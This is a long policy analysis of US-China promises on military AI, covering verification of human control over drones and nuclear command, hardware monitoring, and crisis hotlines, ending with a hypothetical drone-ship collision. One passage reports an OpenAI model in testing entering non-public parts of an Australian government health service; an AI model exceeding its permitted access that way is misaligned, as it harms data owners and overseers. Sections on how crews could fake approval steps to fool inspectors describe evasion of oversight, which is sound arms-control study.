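The objection is especially strong against the Lima promise. The United States had a broader policy of its own before the meeting, and MacCarthy and Schonander of Brookings believe that both governments already wanted what they promised. If so, even perfect compliance would not be evidence that promises change conduct. The promise would still have value, because each side learned something about the other's intentions and because those intentions could change. For example, a Chinese leader who feared a surprise attack might one day want to automate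 a launch, which would be the first real test of the promise.

The most direct evidence that a promise changed a government's conduct is a plan the government made before the promise and then abandoned, such as one for a weapon it had already paid to develop. Internal records of officials citing the promise when they rejected an option would be almost as good, but such records usually take decades to appear.

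Outsiders can also compare conduct that a promise covers with similar conduct that it does not. If the 2015 promise had caused the fall in break-ins, commercial theft should have dropped while ordinary espionage continued, and it should have dropped first in the United States, where the promise applied. FireEye reported a decline across the United States and 25 other countries combined that began before the promise, which suggests a broader cause. The Black Sea ramming suggests that the 1972 agreement did affect conduct, since one of the worst incidents happened where its rules did not clearly apply.

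The most convincing evidence comes from cases where a government would have gained by breaking its promise. In 1983 the Soviet navy wanted to keep the Americans away from the wreckage of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, but it stopped harassing them. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly faced a comparable choice over Lima or Shenzhen.

The Pentagon's overdue update of its directive on autonomous weapons could provide some early evidence of whether the Shenzhen agreement with Xi changes US conduct. The current version calls for "appropriate" human judgment and exempts cyber operations. If the new one required a human to approve every major operation, including cyberattacks, and officials cited the agreement as the reason, it would be difficult to argue that the United States had promised only what it was already doing. Evidence of a change in China's conduct would be harder to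 find because the People's Liberation Army publishes no equivalent directive.

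## Whether promises about military AI can be checked

Even a new Pentagon directive would show only what American forces are ordered to do, not whether they obey. To judge whether the other side is keeping a promise of human control, each government would need evidence about the weapons and the people who use them.

Missiles are easier to inspect than AI because they are large, expensive and slow to build. The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI.

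### Why software is harder to inspect

The same armed drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and the difference may be "just a setting" (Kallenborn 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*). A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for guns and bomb bays. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024).

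Inspectors could in theory read a drone's control software, but Altmann, a German physicist who studies disarmament, expects armed forces to reject this as far too intrusive. An inspection would also prove little, because engineers could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Altmann concludes that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own. Deleting software is also harder to verify than destroying a missile. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile and subtract one from the total, but copies of a program deleted from one computer may remain on others.

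If the software contains a neural network, even full access does not show inspectors how it will behave. Researchers are trying to explain these networks in terms people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that their methods cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector might therefore confirm that an approval button exists without learning how the system chooses what to show the person who presses it.

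Inspections would also expose secrets, since anyone who can study target-recognition software can look for ways to fool it. Military and civilian AI also share much of the same equipment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such overlaps affect arms control, contrasting missile silos, which are easy to recognize, with biotechnology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The same data center can likewise serve shoppers, scientists and an air force.

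### When inspections reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between transparency and secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control in general. They model two states, one of which could secretly arm while the other tries to detect it. A deal has to meet two requirements:

1. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to make it a bad bet. Call the lowest level of monitoring that achieves this m. The more a state could gain by cheating, the higher m is.
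2. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than to keep the deal. Call the highest level that is still safe s.
3. If satellites and spies already provide m, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If not, they need inspections, and a deal is possible only if m is no higher than s.

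If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no limit to how much inspection it could safely accept. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Monitoring would not have to be perfect for both sides to be better off with the deal than without it.

The historical cases fit the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere," then realized it could not accept the same inspections at home. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators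 settled for less intrusive checks, including a sensor at one factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of others.

Iraq is the most worrying case. By 1996 it had suspended its programs to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it still obstructed inspectors. The office that hid the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. If China or the United States refused to let inspectors examine its military software, that would be equally weak evidence of cheating.

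Military AI meets both requirements poorly. Engineers can change software quickly and out of sight, which raises m, and the software is used in some of the most secret parts of each military, which lowers s. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar importance.

Their model leaves out some of the politics. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept and did not come from any instrument. Opponents of a deal can always demand more certainty. Politics can also help bring agreements about. In a later book, Vaynman argues that states that had relied on informal understandings may hedge by making lightly monitored agreements when a change of leader or unrest at home makes the future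 uncertain.

### An illustration: the approval button

Suppose the two governments have promised that a human will approve every drone strike. An inspector visits a control station and watches an operator press an approval button before a drone fires at a practice target. Before the visit, the inspector thought the drones were as likely to comply as not. In this example, whose figures are invented, all compliant drones show the approval step, but so do 95 percent of non-compliant ones, because their crews can switch it on for visitors.

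Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system complies, now that the inspector has seen the step:

P(complies | step seen) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.5 / 0.975 ≈ 0.51

For example, if 100 of 200 systems comply, and all 100 show the step along with 95 of the others, then 195 systems pass and about 51 percent of those comply. The visit has therefore raised the inspector's confidence that a system complies from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

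Seeing the step in place barely changes an inspector's estimate, whatever it was before the visit. An inspector who thought compliance 20 percent likely would now think it 21 percent likely, and one who began at 80 percent would move to 81. Repeating the visit doesn't help much, because a crew that switched the step on once can do it again. The visit is decisive only when the step is missing, which happens with five of the 200 systems.

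Evidence of compliance is useful only if it is hard for a cheat to produce. For example, if every compliant system passed an inspection but only one in ten non-compliant systems did, a pass would raise the inspector's confidence that a system complies from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

### Seven ways to check

| Method | What it could establish | What it would reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
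| Declarations of doctrine | What a government says its rules are | Little | Usable now |
| Exchange of testing procedures | Whether the other side knows how its systems can fail | Which weaknesses worry each military | Usable now, within limits of secrecy |
| Observed exercises | How crews work while observers watch | Tactics, speed and communications | Long used for conventional forces |
| Records of human approval | That a person approved a particular attack | What the operator saw, after a delay | Parts exist, but the whole system needs testing |
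| Monitoring of computing hardware | How large data centers use their chips | Computing capacity and possibly commercial or military secrets | Site visits possible now; the most reliable methods unfinished |
| Intelligence collection | Orders, reaction speeds, the contents of wreckage | Sources, if a government publishes its evidence | In use |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Hidden orders or programs | Whatever the insider knows | Simple to set up, politically difficult |

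Outsiders can compare a declaration with a military's training, purchases and exercises, if they can see them. They can also learn from changes in wording. A year after Lima, China's arms control white paper called for human control of "relevant weapon systems," which SIPRI (2026) describes as a return to a broader formulation. China may have meant to extend the principle beyond nuclear weapons or to avoid repeating a specific promise about them, but the wording alone doesn't show which.

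Exchanging testing procedures would show that each side knows what can go wrong, such as operators approving whatever the software recommends, but not that either side fixes the problems it finds. Secrecy is already a problem in testing civilian models. A US executive order of June 2026 set up government tests of how well advanced models can hack, and Asia Society notes that the benchmark is classified because its thresholds could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. The Pentagon would presumably guard its tests of weapons at least as closely.

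Exercises have the same weakness as the approval button, since the host chooses how the drones operate that day. But observers would learn more from an exercise than from the button. If a handful of operators ran hundreds of drones that kept adapting to events, nobody could be approving each attack. Altmann also recommends inspecting bases and exchanging photographs and basic data about uncrewed weapons. European states do this for tanks under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military openness.

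Technical records come closest to solving the problem of software that changes after an inspection, because they concern attacks that have already happened. Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed such a system in 2013. It would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given and the names of the operator and commander. The drone separately records when it fired. The country that owns the drone keeps both recordings.
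2. A computer turns each recording into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the recording would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
3. The control station sends its code to the drone straight after the attack. The time stamps and the code stored on the drone show that the two were in contact.
4. An international body collects the codes, either at inspections or over a secure link.
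5. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the body picks some attacks at random or because they look suspicious. It asks for the recordings, computes their codes again and compares them with the ones it holds.

Matching codes would prove that nobody had altered a recording since the attack, but a military could still have filmed an operator pressing a button that did nothing. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study how states might cheat. But the recording would show how long the operator had and what was on the screen, both of which matter in judging whether the approval was real human control. The extra cost would be small, because militaries already record remote attacks.

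*AI Verification*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes limiting software inspections to the subsystem that controls the use of force, so that inspectors can confirm no AI can operate it. This would protect more secrets than reading all the code, but engineers could still change the subsystem later.

Intelligence agencies can look for signs of autonomous weapons without the other side's permission. Kallenborn suggests looking for drones that react faster than a person could, and examining wreckage. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly acted without human control, while one without a specialized AI chip probably did not. But hundreds of drones flying preset routes can look like an autonomous swarm, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made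 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya on its own. A senior Turkish defense official denied that anyone had used it that way, though he acknowledged that Turkish drones could use the technology.

Whistleblowers can reveal violations that no sensor would detect. Coe and Vaynman recount that much of what the world learned about Iraq's hidden biological weapons program came after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programs simple enough to start now, but the programs' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small team could switch off an approval step, so few people may be in a position to report it. The United States and China would also have to let soldiers report military secrets to outsiders, which both now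 treat as a serious crime.

### Training runs and fielded weapons

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns computing hardware, and most of it was not designed for promises like those from Lima and Shenzhen. Its aim is to detect whether a country is training or running very large AI models in breach of an agreement. Training, in which a model learns from data, takes thousands of specialized chips running for months for the most advanced models. The data centers that house these chips use a great deal of power, so outsiders have something physical to look for.

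Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check such activity. Chips could log their own work, devices on the cables between chips could intercept data, and sensors could measure power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence gathering. They think that all six could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make much more progress.

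*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data center inspections as possible now, though they are labor-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, but this method would not detect a cluster that a government had failed to declare. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check a halt to AI research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

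These methods would miss most fielded weapons. A drone can recognize a tank with a small model on a single chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors from its analysis, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. Inspectors might detect the training of a large model that later advises commanders, but they could miss a copy running on a few servers at a headquarters. Baker and colleagues think that logs on the chips and devices on the cables might track even such small uses, if the model could run only on monitored hardware. Neither military is likely to accept that restriction for its command systems.

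Monitoring data centers risks exposing national secrets. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors could learn how quickly each country can mobilize computing power and which sites support national security. Better AI tools would help them detect violations but also extract more secrets from the same data. The inspected government might then offer less data, leaving the other side less certain of compliance and more inclined to demand access. Monitoring training runs, even perfectly, also would not show whether a drone had waited for human approval.

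### Two replies to the pessimists

Supporters of unverified promises can answer that some promises need little checking because neither side would gain much by breaking them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a weak temptation to cheat makes m low. Supporters can also cite Uppsala University (2026), which reports that nearly 40 percent of all arms control agreements operate without any oversight, though it considers such agreements fragile.

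This reply works well for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that neither Biden nor Xi would have given that decision to a machine anyway. But a leader who feared a first strike would be more tempted to break the promise, at the moment when the other side most wanted proof. The reply is much weaker for warning software, because minutes matter there and the systems are among the most secret in either country. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from escalating to nuclear use. Experts could compare designs without giving each other access to their command systems, but neither side would know whether the other had installed the firebreaks.

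This reply doesn't work for autonomous weapons, because the gains from cheating are too large. A drone that doesn't wait for a human can fire before one that does, and it can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. In his 2025 National Security Strategy, Trump promised that the United States would dominate autonomous weapons, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI.

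The other reply is that partial evidence may still deter cheating. Kallenborn expects checks after an attack to discourage the most flagrant violations, though not all of them. Suppose the inspection in the illustration catches 5 percent of cheats and intelligence, working independently, catches half. A cheat would then escape both 47.5 percent of the time. The detection formula for repeated promises implies that a government would find restraint worthwhile if it valued next year at about 66 percent of this one, compared with 95 percent under inspection alone. False alarms would reduce that gain, and a fast crew or a swarm on preset routes could cause one.

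Autonomous weapons would leave plenty of such evidence, but mostly in a war. If American and Chinese drones were already attacking each other, the threat to abandon a promise about human approval would do little to deter violations. Deterrence is more plausible in peacetime encounters at sea, as with the 1972 rules for warships, where each side can film the other's drones. Wreckage from other countries' wars could also show what exported American or Chinese drones can do, though not how either military operates its own.

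Nuclear command offers much less evidence of this kind. Leaders hope never to order a nuclear strike, and without one nobody can collect wreckage or time reactions. At most, intelligence agencies might learn something from exercises or intercepted orders.

### What the official talks have covered

Besides declarations, which the promises themselves are, officials have publicly raised only one of the seven methods, the exchange of testing procedures that Bessent expected from the dialogue. He was referring to new models in general, not fielded weapons, and no public record shows that the exchange has taken place. In September he had called for the world's two leading AI powers to be more open with each other (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*), but he was promoting the system of incident alerts, not checks on weapons. In the remarks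 that AsiaOne published, he mentioned no way to check the Shenzhen promise.

Some Chinese experts doubt that the two governments are ready to go further. Sun Chenghao (2026) writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that verification problems and a lack of trust complicate any dialogue about nuclear weapons and AI. On military questions, Sun wants the two governments to deepen the principles they already share before "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation."

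Unofficial talks have covered more topics, including the white paper on testing military AI and Colin Kahl's proposal for advance notice of drone swarm exercises. Experts could also test verification methods before any government agrees to use them. Daley cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later built these methods into the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Altmann thinks researchers could first test approval records in simulations, without access to either country's weapons.

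## Whether crisis channels work when they are needed

Neither government can check much about the other's military AI, so an officer who saw a foreign drone behave unexpectedly would have to rely on the other side's explanation. American and Chinese officials have been setting up communication lines for such situations since 1998, but in most of the serious incidents since then, China has answered late or not at all.

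### Five channels between the two militaries

| Channel | Function | Level | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Reviewing unsafe encounters at sea and in the air | Naval and air force officers | Active; its working group met in Hawaii on 28–29 May |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Annual review of the whole military relationship | Senior defense officials below ministerial rank | Resumed in January 2024; the last well-documented round was in Beijing that September |
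| Defense telephone link, 2008 | Calls between leaders, with video since 2015 | Defense ministers and top commanders | In place, but either side can refuse a call |
| Rules of behavior for encounters, 2014 | Signals and safe distances when ships or aircraft meet | Captains and pilots | In use; non-binding |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, 2020 | Planning how to communicate in a crisis | Working-level officials and officers | Active; fourth meeting on 2–3 November |

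Only the telephone link and the 2014 rules are meant for use during an incident. The other three are meetings where officers review past incidents or plan for future ones. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes two additional lines, both civilian: a secure telephone link between the presidents, announced in April 1998, and a cybercrime hotline from 2016.

The Hawaii meeting in May 2026 shows what the maritime agreement is for. According to the Chinese navy, officers assessed how the two sides had applied the 2014 rules over the past year and discussed ways to make encounters safer (Jiang, 2026, *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*). The Chinese delegation also objected to American "close-in reconnaissance," as it usually does.

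The working group on crisis communications operates at a fairly low level. In November Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, the deputy head of a bureau in the Chinese military's foreign relations office. They discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to the Pentagon account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). This was only the fourth meeting since the two militaries set up the group in 2020, although the Pentagon calls the meetings annual. By August 2021, defense officials from the two countries had gone more than nine months without meeting on crisis management, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

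AI does not appear in the public accounts of either 2026 meeting. The Chinese defense ministry's summary of the November session, published by Global Times (2026), refers only generally to avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". Officers meeting in Hawaii could still have raised drone ships as a matter of safety at sea, and the "additional channels" might one day include a line for such ships. Neither military has announced any such discussion or line.

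### The record under strain

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The two presidents had had a direct telephone link for a year, but President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days.

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The maritime agreement had been in place for three years, but it provided for meetings rather than emergency contact. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited 12 hours for the Chinese foreign ministry to answer his call.

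The defense telephone link did not guarantee contact in a crisis. When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China canceled the policy talks, the maritime meetings and talks between regional commanders. It did not announce that it was closing the link, but neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the top American officer, could reach his counterpart during the visit.

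Six months later, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon off South Carolina. Austin asked for a call over the link, but Defense Minister Wei Fenghe refused. The Chinese defense ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for one. Freeman and McFarland point out that American officials had understood the link to be for this kind of event.

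Other attempts at contact did little better. The American commander in the Pacific had a standing request to speak to the Chinese general responsible for the area around Taiwan. Inquirer's *The China-US military chill* reported that the conversation had not happened, though some lower-level contact continued. At a conference in Singapore that June, Austin spoke only briefly with China's new defense minister at a dinner, according to The Express Tribune. Secretary of State Antony Blinken raised the military channels in Beijing two weeks later but left without an agreement to reopen them, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

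The channels reopened in stages after the Woodside summit. The policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the maritime meetings in April. On 31 May the two defense ministers held their first face-to-face talks in 18 months and confirmed plans to convene the crisis working group, according to Semafor (2024). In September Admiral Samuel Paparo, the new American commander in the Pacific, spoke with the head of China's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea.

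The recovery was fragile. In November 2024, China's defense minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Three days earlier, Biden and Xi had published their promise on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima. The leaders' promise evidently did not guarantee that their defense ministers would talk that same week.

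American officials are more optimistic now. In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China policy, said that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years," according to Robson in the newspaper Stars and Stripes. He was speaking at a Chinese embassy reception during a calm period. A year earlier Politico had judged, in a report quoted by the American military magazine The Watch, that the revived talks had not produced a reliable crisis link at any level. No publicly known confrontation on the scale of the balloon incident has tested the channels since.

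The one clear success came in the fall of 2020, when Chinese commanders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. Milley used the telephone link to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, through which the Pentagon had learned of the Chinese fears.

China took the US call in 2020, when it thought it might be in danger and wanted information. It refused calls when it was angry or had not yet decided how to respond. These cases are few and probably skewed, because refused calls make news and successful ones may stay secret. But if the pattern holds, China would be more likely to take a call warning that an American weapon was out of control and heading its way than a call explaining the incident after the weapon had killed someone.

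### Seatbelts for speeders

Many Chinese strategists think that reliable crisis lines make crises more likely. Freeman and McFarland compare this to the way a driver who feels protected may drive faster. If Washington can count on a telephone call to contain a collision, the strategists argue, it has less reason to keep its ships and planes away from the Chinese coast. Rules for encounters also treat American patrols as normal, and Beijing wants them to stop.

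An article on the website China-US Focus describes this as a choice between preventing crises and managing them. In the Chinese view, two militaries that stay apart do not need a hotline. Washington answers that international law lets it operate in these waters and that it intends to keep doing so. In its view, encounters will therefore happen, and both sides need a way to limit the damage.

American warships kept sailing through the Taiwan Strait while most of the military channels were closed, from August 2022 until late 2023. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in two years, more than in the previous decade. Closing the channels therefore does not seem to have kept American forces away, and it did not make encounters safer. This is evidence against the Chinese argument that American forces would be more careful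 without the channels. Chinese strategists could reply that the effect would take longer to appear, or that the number of intercepts mainly reflects how many American planes were there to intercept.

Freeman and McFarland also find less principled reasons for China's silence. Chinese military writers describe a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick, reassuring call would waste that chance. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, cannot safely be as open as the United States.

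The Chinese system also makes a fast reply difficult. Orders travel down more easily than information travels up, and an official who speaks to a foreign government without permission risks being accused of foreign influence. Officials therefore wait until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. The 12-hour wait in 2001 fits this explanation. The refusal in 2023 looks deliberate, since the defense ministry gave its reason publicly. Better equipment and procedures might shorten a delay like the one in 2001, but they would not help when a minister does not want to talk.

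### The Washington–Moscow hotline

American expectations of crisis lines come largely from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, which carried only text. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Text gave leaders time to read carefully before they replied.

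The hotline was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message to President Lyndon Johnson. The American end of the line was in the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later recalled that he learned it went no further only when the duty officer called him about the message. He had to have it extended to the White House that morning, almost four years after the link had opened.

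Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about 20 hotline messages during the Six-Day War. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, in the eastern Mediterranean. Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward the ship and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, and without an explanation their officers might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance in Syria. Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria while his diplomats pressed Israel to stop, and a ceasefire took hold that day.

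The hotline therefore carried a threat as well as reassurance, and the two leaders might have avoided a clash without it, since neither wanted to fight. But the message about the Liberty was useful because it explained a military movement while the other side was watching it, which a slower channel could not have done.

Washington and Moscow later used the link dozens of times, and in 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises."

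The old hotline may also offer a technical lesson. Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, proposes a text line between the United States and China that would let an officer acknowledge a message without formally replying. Freeman and McFarland think this would suit the Chinese system, because a junior officer could confirm receipt without committing anyone. They also suggest regular, low-profile meetings like those the two governments began holding in the 1950s, when they did not recognize each other. Some of those meetings were little more than shouting matches, but historians credit the talks with lowering the risk of war at several points.

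### The memorandum that nobody has announced signing

After meeting Dong Jun in November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the two countries would set up new military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate." Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits* (2026) reported that the two sides had been discussing ways to improve communication. When the visit ended, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible."

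By early December there was no public report that the memorandum had been signed, and it probably remains unsigned. The two accounts of the working group's November meeting do not mention it, though it shares most of its name with the group and the "additional channels" discussed there may well belong in it. The Shenzhen summit produced no announcement either, and Bessent did not mention the memorandum in the remarks AsiaOne published.

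The only public explanation for the delay is second-hand. On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post and its unnamed sources, reported that negotiators were trying to finish before Shenzhen but that disagreements inside the Trump administration had slowed them. The report does not identify the opponents or their objections. If it is accurate, Washington caused the delay this time, although it has usually been the side asking for more communication.

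Neither government has published a draft. The name suggests that the document covers how the two sides would contact each other and avoid incidents, and Profile links it to the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait. It is unknown whether it covers drones or any other use of AI. A visit to China by Hegseth would be an obvious occasion to sign it. Reporters have asked the Chinese defense ministry about such a visit twice since early November.

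Signing the memorandum would be weak evidence that China would follow it in a crisis, because China has often negotiated such arrangements to repair relations after one crisis and then ignored them in the next. To improve on the telephone link, the memorandum would need to settle practical matters, such as which office answers at night and how soon it must acknowledge a message.

### The AI incident channel and a rival design

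Even less is known about the AI incident channel the presidents agreed on in September. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said that either government could swiftly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own "super intelligence" models. Officials were still setting up the channel in mid-November, and neither government has since announced that it is working. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American proposal left out chip export controls, which removes one likely source of disputes.

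The most developed public alternative is a standing body modeled on the maritime agreement of 1998. Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) propose it in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*.

| Question | AI incident channel, as made public | IAPS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it? | Not public | A coordinating group under appointed representatives, with subgroups of technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists |
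| What counts as an incident? | "Serious" incidents, with no published threshold | Officials work out shared definitions and categories |
| What happens between incidents? | A separate AI dialogue on risks and benefits | Routine exchange of information on risks, incidents and domestic rules |
| What follows an alert? | Not public | Consultation and a joint look back at the incident |
| Are military systems included? | Not stated | Yes: cybersecurity subgroups cover military matters, and existing defense channels handle physical systems |

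The lack of an agreed threshold for reporting incidents matters even for civilian systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing training and testing got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, some American officials might have considered the incident too minor to report, while Chinese officials might have treated it as an intrusion into a state network. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

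It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. Trump uses "super intelligence" so broadly that the program steering a drone ship could count as one of America's "models." But officials from economic ministries negotiated the channel, and their public examples have been about advanced commercial systems. Lawyers for either government could argue that a collision at sea should be handled through another channel.

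Godek and Elmgren want the existing maritime agreement, policy talks and telephone link adapted to handle military AI "in the physical world." The advantage is that naval officers, who understand collisions, would deal with them. But the most dangerous incidents would also go through the channels with the worst record in a crisis.

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. The history of the maritime agreement partly supports this. The agreement is 28 years old and has resumed after every suspension, including the one in 2022, but it did not help anyone reach Beijing in 2001. A body built on the same model would probably be good at writing definitions and reviewing old incidents, but it would still need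 a separate line that someone answers at once.

The proposal may also never be put into practice. CSIS's *Don't Blink* cites Michael Swaine, a specialist in crisis management, who has observed that American and Chinese experts have agreed on many such mechanisms in unofficial talks but that governments have implemented few of them.

### An illustration: a drone ship rams a frigate

Suppose an American drone ship is patrolling the South China Sea on a winter night. Its software mistakes the lights of a Chinese frigate for two small boats and steers between them. At 2:10 a.m. in Beijing, which is 1:10 p.m. the previous day in Washington, it hits the frigate and kills two sailors. Nobody ordered an attack. Even if both the AI incident channel and the defense telephone link are working, a warning still has to get through eight steps.

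1. Someone on the American side has to notice. The frigate's crew knows at once that a ship has hit it. The American operator on shore may see only that the video has stopped, which could also mean bad weather or jamming. The government that should send the warning may be the last to understand what happened.
2. The two ships have to communicate. The 2014 rules assume that a captain can radio the other vessel, but nobody is aboard this one. If the collision also cut the operator's radio relay, the frigate's captain hears nothing and may take the silence as hostile. The rules may not even apply, because the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew.
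3. The Americans have to find the cause. Part of the evidence is in the drone ship's computers, and the Chinese crew may seize the vessel. In December 2016 a Chinese ship took an American underwater drone from the same sea, acknowledged the American radio messages asking for it back, and then ignored them. This time commanders might wipe the computers remotely to protect their secrets, and so destroy the proof that it was an accident.
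4. Officials have to choose a line. The Treasury's negotiators may regard the collision as a naval matter, while the Pentagon may regard it as an AI incident. Each can lose an hour waiting for the other, or both can send messages that don't match.
5. Someone has to approve the wording. Lawyers will resist an admission of fault, and at this stage "unexplained malfunction" is the honest description. It also sounds evasive.
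6. The message has to reach a person who can act on it. By now it is 4 a.m. in Beijing. If the line ends in a civilian ministry, the duty officer must find someone in the navy before anyone can tell the frigate to hold its fire. The hotline had much the same flaw in 1967, when it stopped at the Pentagon.
7. The Chinese leadership has to believe it. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, to gain time. Washington could support its message with a step that an attacker would avoid, such as stopping every other drone ship that runs the same software and making each one broadcast its position. Chinese radar operators could confirm this within minutes.
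8. Beijing has to reply. If it follows past practice, nobody will answer until the top leaders have decided what they want, which took 12 hours in 2001 and several days in 1999. In the meantime the frigate's captain, with two dead sailors and an unidentified vessel alongside, has to decide what to do without guidance from anyone who has read the message.

If each of the eight steps had a 90 percent chance of going well, independently of the others, all eight would succeed only about 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The 90 percent figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a line can fail often even when every step is fairly reliable. If the two governments had agreed in advance which line to use for a drone collision, and had written a standard first notice that left blame for later, as Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes, steps 4 and 5 would be close to automatic and the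 chance of success would rise to about 53 percent.

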